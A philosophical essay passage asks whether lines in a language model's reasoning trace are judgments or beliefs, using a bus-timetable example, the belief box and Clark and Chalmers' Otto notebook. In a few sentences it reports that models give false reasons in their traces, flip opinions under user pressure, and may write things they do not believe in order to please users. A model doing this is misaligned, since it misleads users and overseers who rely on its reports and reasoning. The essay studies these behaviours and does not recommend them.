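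"Wait, that is wrong" has the form of a judgment about an earlier line. Levy and colleagues warn that a similar phrase, "I need to reconsider this approach", might encode something that only the model can use rather than express any reflection. A more ordinary possibility is that the activations already registered an error and the sentence reports it. Another is that "Wait" was an unlikely token sampled by chance, and the model finds an error only because it then looks for one. In that case, the sentence would function more like the question "Is that right?" than like an answer to it.

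The model's later treatment of the earlier line helps to distinguish these cases. If the model abandons the line for good, something has settled that the line was wrong, but if it rereads the line and decides that it was correct, "that is wrong" settled nothing. Buckner observes that some language models switch back and forth between incompatible opinions for as long as a user keeps telling them they are mistaken. He was describing models without the later modifications that make their output more stable, so this may not hold for current ones. But if a model's trace alternated in this way, neither "x = 4" nor "Wait, that is wrong" would be a judgment, however firmly the model stated each.

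Finally, the same model can produce different conclusions when run twice on one prompt. One trace may end with "391 is prime" and the other with "391 = 17 × 23, so it is not prime". If the thinker is the model's weights, it seems to have made both judgments. If each run is a separate thinker, each has made one judgment, and they disagree as two people might.

Comșa and Shanahan restrict their test to a single response, which they treat as the product of one entity. They do this because a program could give one model the record of another model's conversation, and it would continue as if it had taken part. The same restriction makes sense for reasoning traces, because lines can affect each other within a trace but not across separate traces. With this restriction, though, a judgment in a trace may settle a question only until the run ends.

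The two conclusions can also become evidence for something else. Comșa and Shanahan mention a method by Zhen Lin and colleagues that estimates a model's uncertainty by generating several answers and measuring their similarity, and they suggest that a model could do this itself before replying. Each conclusion would then be an input to the reply, even if it had settled the question in the run that produced it. Agreement between runs would be less informative if the program always chose the most probable token, because every run would then be the same.

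### When a written step is a judgment

A written "p" is a judgment if the question was open until the model wrote the sentence, and the model then relies on p for the rest of the run, outside any supposition, without reassessing whether it is true. The question can be open even if the model is almost certain to write "340". But if the activations at the equals sign would have determined the later steps whatever the model wrote, the model made the judgment earlier and the sentence only reports it.

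A sentence in a reasoning trace is an input to the judgment that p if it contributes to some other event that settles whether p. That event might be a check in a later forward pass, a score from a separate evaluator or a comparison of several runs. The same sentence can be a judgment on one question and an input to another, as "17 × 20 = 340" can be when a model uses it to reach the judgment that 17 × 24 is 408.

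A reasoning step is neither a judgment nor an input to one if the model supposes it without drawing any conclusion from it, copies it without relying on it, or uses it to report a settled result that no later step uses. The same is true if nothing in the run settles the question, even if the trace ends with a confident answer.

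## Whether a sentence in a reasoning trace can count as a belief

When a person silently says "It will rain today", the words are gone within seconds, and any belief they produced has to persist in some other form. A line in a reasoning trace stays in the text, where the model can still use it hundreds of tokens later. So even if writing "17 × 20 = 340" is never a judgment, we can still ask whether the sentence left in the trace is a belief.

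### The belief box

Fodor's theory of belief makes this a natural question. He held that people think in Mentalese, and that to believe that it will rain is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning in the right causal role. Philosophers often describe this role using Stephen Schiffer's image of a "belief box". A woman with the sentence in her belief box takes an umbrella, while a gardener hoping for rain might have the same sentence in her "desire box". A sentence is in the belief box if the person's mind uses it as a belief; the box is not a literal part of the brain.

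Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a more general view, which Fodor shared with Fred Dretske, that a system believes that p if it has an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role. The state need not be a sentence. Fodor's version suits reasoning traces best because a trace consists of sentences, some of which might be the vehicles of beliefs.

The belief box image is easy to misapply, because a trace already looks like a box of sentences. A sentence is in the belief box because of how the model uses it, not merely because it appears in the model's context (the text the model can currently read).

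### What a sentence would need

To be a belief token, a sentence needs a stable meaning for the model, whatever it means to an English reader. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. First, a state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Second, the state must be able to be wrong. By these standards, "350" would have a stable meaning for a model that wrote it whenever it meant 340 and always read it back as 340, but not for a model that read it as 340 in one line and 350 in the next.

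The model also has to use the sentence as a premise without reasoning further about whether it is true, and the sentence has to remain available while the matter is relevant. Finally, the sentence must stop serving as a premise if the model retracts it. This last condition is hard for a trace to meet because an ordinary model can only add to its text. It can't cross out a line, as someone might in a diary, so it has to write a correction later and then treat the earlier line differently, although the earlier tokens are still there.

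### A trace about a bus

Suppose a woman asks a model which bus she should take to the library. She gives it the timetable, the library's website and her brother's opinion, and the model writes:

1. Her brother says, "The library is open until 8", but its website lists 6 as the closing time.
2. The 4.50 bus takes 45 minutes, so it arrives at 5.25.
3. Wait, that is wrong. It arrives at 5.35.
4. Suppose she takes the next bus, at 5.20. Then she arrives at 6.05, after the library has closed.
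5. So she needs to catch the 4.50 bus.

If writing a sentence in its reasoning trace were enough for the model to believe it, the model would believe that the library is open until 8, that the 4.50 bus arrives at both 5.25 and 5.35, and that the woman is taking the 5.20. Later forward passes can attend to all of these sentences equally well.

The brother's sentence is not a belief token because the model doesn't use it as a premise. In line 4, the model treats 6.05 as too late, which makes sense only if the library closes at 6. The model may believe that the brother *said* 8, which is different from believing that the library closes at 8.

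The model does use the supposition as a premise when it works out the time of 6.05, but only within line 4. Line 5 doesn't assume that she takes the 5.20. The model may go on believing that *if* she takes that bus, she will arrive too late. No single sentence in the trace means this, because the "if" and the "then" are in separate sentences. So a model can reach a belief by writing, even when no one sentence it wrote could be that belief.

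The retracted line is harder to classify. The model corrected it before using it, so there is no evidence that "it arrives at 5.25" was ever in the belief box. Whether the line is there now depends on what the model does next. If the model tells the woman she will have 25 minutes in the library, it is relying on 5.35. If it tells her she will have 35, it is still using the line it retracted.

There is a good case for counting "It arrives at 5.35" as a belief token, because line 5 depends on the bus arriving before 6. The case for the conclusion in line 5 is weaker if the model only repeats it to the woman. It would be stronger if she then asked when to leave her desk and the model used the conclusion to work out the time. But some programs delete the trace before the user's next message. The model would then have to rely on the answer it gave her, and line 5 could no longer be a belief token.

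### What the answer about judgment implies

If writing "It arrives at 5.35" was a judgment, the sentence may be a belief token for as long as it stays in the context. Writing the sentence would start the belief, and the sentence would then be the belief's vehicle. In people, a passing event normally starts a belief and a lasting memory stores it, but in a trace the same tokens could be involved in both.

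Even if writing a sentence is a judgment, the sentence may not be the resulting belief, because a judgment can start a belief that is stored somewhere else. When a model uses a cache, one could say that the stored activations are the belief and the written sentence is only their source. This distinction usually makes little difference, since the activations encode the sentence. It matters if an experimenter changes the activations without changing the words. If the model then treated the bus as arriving at 5.45 while the text still read 5.35, the activations would be the better candidate for the belief.

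If written steps are only inputs to judgment, the sentence "It arrives at 5.35" helps cause a belief located elsewhere, presumably in the activations of later passes. The model can use the sentence as evidence of when the bus arrives, and a researcher can use it as evidence of what the model believes, but neither use makes it a belief. Similarly, a thermometer reading can cause a man to believe that it is freezing, and a neighbor who sees him read it can guess what he believes, but the reading isn't his belief.

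### Otto's notebook

A written sentence may still be a belief even if writing it was not a judgment. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes down what he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too.

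Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. As *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2020) points out, this conclusion depends on the notebook having the functional role of belief. It doesn't depend on the act of writing, because Otto may have judged where the museum was when he heard the address and then copied it down mechanically.

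Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook entry a belief. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They consider it debatable whether the last feature is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

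Reasoning traces meet the requirement of easy access. A written token carries much less information than the cache, but a weak link need not prevent belief. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman, Lucy, whose memory has only a weak link to the rest of her mind, and say she still believes what she can retrieve.

The trace less clearly meets the requirement of regular use. The model always has the trace available, but Clark's restatement of the requirement in *Memento's Revenge* adds that the person must typically use the resource. Attention heads may give a line almost no weight, and Zhao and colleagues found that models' answers depended very little on many of their written steps. Clark and Chalmers also say that they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook just once. A trace written for one bus journey and then deleted is rather like that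 guidebook if the thinker is the model's weights, but if the thinker is a single run, the trace has been there since the run began to reason.

Automatic endorsement applies only to some lines. Otto's notebook might contain the sentence "Bob thinks the museum is on 51st Street", and Otto wouldn't go to 51st Street because of it. The brother's claim about the library is similar. A model is more likely to accept its own plain statements, such as "It arrives at 5.35", without checking them, although it may check a line without writing anything about it.

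The requirement of past endorsement is the hardest to apply, because the endorsement would have to be conscious, and nobody has established that models are conscious. Without that requirement, an experimenter could give a model a belief by typing a sentence into its trace, if the model then relied on it. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar question about tampering with Otto's notebook but do not answer it.

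### Whether reading makes the notebook an input

One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, so the entry is only an input. Before he looks, he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street after reading it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that one could equally say that Inga at first believes only that her memory contains the address. He considers that step needless because she simply uses her memory, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way.

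This reply also limits what Carruthers' argument can show about belief. He denies that a silent sentence is a judgment because it needs further processing before it has a judgment's effects. But an ordinary standing belief also has to be retrieved before it guides action. So needing to be read doesn't by itself prevent a written line from being a standing belief, even if it prevents the line from being a judgment. But if the model works out whether the line is true every time it reads it, it is treating the line as evidence rather than as a belief, as a careful person might treat a stranger's remark.

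Kim Sterelny, whose objection Clark discusses, argues that people have good reason to check what they perceive, because other people can deceive them by tampering with a notebook, whereas the parts of a person's own body evolved to cooperate. Clark answers that people don't always check what they perceive. Sterelny's point seems stronger for a language model than for Otto, because the model's own reasoning, the user's message and a misleading web page all enter the network as tokens. A model that relied on everything in its context would be easy to mislead. It could still rely on its own lines if it could tell them apart from the rest, and Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that Claude can sometimes do this.

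Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that written words have meaning only by convention, and thoughts do not. Clark replies that someone can reason about sets by imagining overlapping circles, and that imagining them is part of thinking even though the overlap has its meaning by convention. He argues that, at most, the written symbols must be linked to internal states that have meaning in their own right. A model's trace would meet this requirement only if the model had such states.

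Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notebook plays much the same role as ordinary memory but denies that it is part of his mind. She argues that standing beliefs aren't mental states, and that the mind consists only of experiences and currently active attitudes. If she is right, "It arrives at 5.35" could do everything that Inga's memory does without being part of a mind. Whether writing the sentence was a judgment would then matter more than whether the sentence is a belief, because a judgment is an active attitude.

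### Traces as a log of thoughts

Chalmers considers a different use of reasoning traces in his work on propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals. He proposes "thought logging", in which a separate program would examine a system's workings and list its attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. It then adopts the goal of making that move and makes it.

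Each log entry identifies an attitude and its content. A log of the bus example would list "she takes the 5.20 bus" as a supposition and "it arrives at 5.35" as a judgment. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to active attitudes or to the most important ones. Ideally, the log would also record which attitudes were the system's reasons for others.

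Reasoning traces could help identify a model's attitudes because they consist of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. Chalmers thinks a trace could at best serve as a kind of thought log. But he warns that traces often misrepresent what happens inside the model, and cites Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose results suggest that models often give false reasons for their answers. Traces are also likely to leave out important attitudes. They are useful mainly for systems that reason by writing, since a trace produced for any other system would play no part in its reasoning.

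False reasons in a trace weaken the case for treating it as a log more than the case for treating its sentences as beliefs. Suppose the model wrote "I got 5.35 by adding 45 minutes to 4.50" when the network had used some other method. The sentence would be false as a record of the calculation, but the model could still rely on 5.35 as the arrival time. Similarly, Otto could misremember who told him the address and still believe that the museum is on 53rd Street.

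A reasoning trace can omit facts that the model uses. To work out that a bus arrives at 5.35, for example, a model may have to use the fact that an hour has 60 minutes, but the trace may not mention it. If the model believes this fact, the belief is presumably stored in its weights. So even if some sentences in a trace are beliefs, they can be only a small share of what the model believes.

### Looking for beliefs in the activations

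Goldstein and Levinstein look for a model's representations in its activations, not in the text it produces. They draw five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognizable patterns of reasoning, match what it represents in structure, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training.

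Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Using probes on the model's activations, the researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. When they altered the activations to change a square, the model predicted moves that fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model represented the board and used that representation.

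Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs, which would also require stable dispositions to act. The most serious problem is that slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behavior. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. This would fit the idea that sentences in a trace are beliefs, since their influence is also limited to one conversation. Another possible answer is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. In that case, a plain statement in a trace might not express a belief.

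They also mention a possible requirement that closely resembles the belief box. To have beliefs, a model might need to tag claims internally as true or false and use these tags when deciding what to write. Such tags could explain how a model with both 5.25 and 5.35 in its context can rely only on 5.35. Researchers disagree about whether models have them. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to train them. They had apparently learned to detect some other feature, such as whether a sentence resembled a simple statement from Wikipedia. This shows that those probes were unreliable, but not that the models lacked tags for truth.

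Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for a belief-like state. It should track the truth, be consistent with the system's other beliefs, be detectable by the same method in different subject areas, and guide what the system writes. The bus trace as a whole fails the consistency test because it contains two arrival times for the same bus. The lines the model still relies on could pass it.

### Belief without a sentence

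Chalmers points out that a system can have beliefs without using a language of thought. On a dispositional view, to believe that p is to be disposed to act and reason as if p were true. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire together. Roughly, someone believes that p if they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true. Schwitzgebel's account, on which a belief is a cluster of dispositions, is also dispositional.

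On these views, no single sentence is a belief, whether it is in a trace, a notebook or the brain. A sentence can only help give someone the relevant dispositions, just as the structure of a glass makes it fragile but isn't the fragility itself.

Researchers could test whether the model believes that the bus arrives at 5.35 by asking it when the woman will arrive, how long she will have in the library, and whether she will have time for a half-hour task. If the model consistently answers as if the bus arrives at 5.35, it has at least some of the dispositions that make up the belief. Researchers could then delete the sentence from the trace, recompute the cache, and ask again. If the answers stayed the same, the model would still have those dispositions without the sentence. Someone who thought the sentence was the belief would have to say that the model had acquired a new token of the same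 belief, perhaps by doing the sum again.

The model might also give inconsistent answers, saying that the bus arrives at 5.35 but that the woman will have 35 minutes in the library. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like Schwitzgebel's cases of "in-between believing", in which a person neither fully believes something nor fully lacks the belief. This seems a better description than saying that the model believes the bus arrives at 5.35, or that it doesn't. But it doesn't explain why the model gave those answers. To explain that, we would need to know whether it used line 3 to answer the first question and the retracted line 2 to answer the second.
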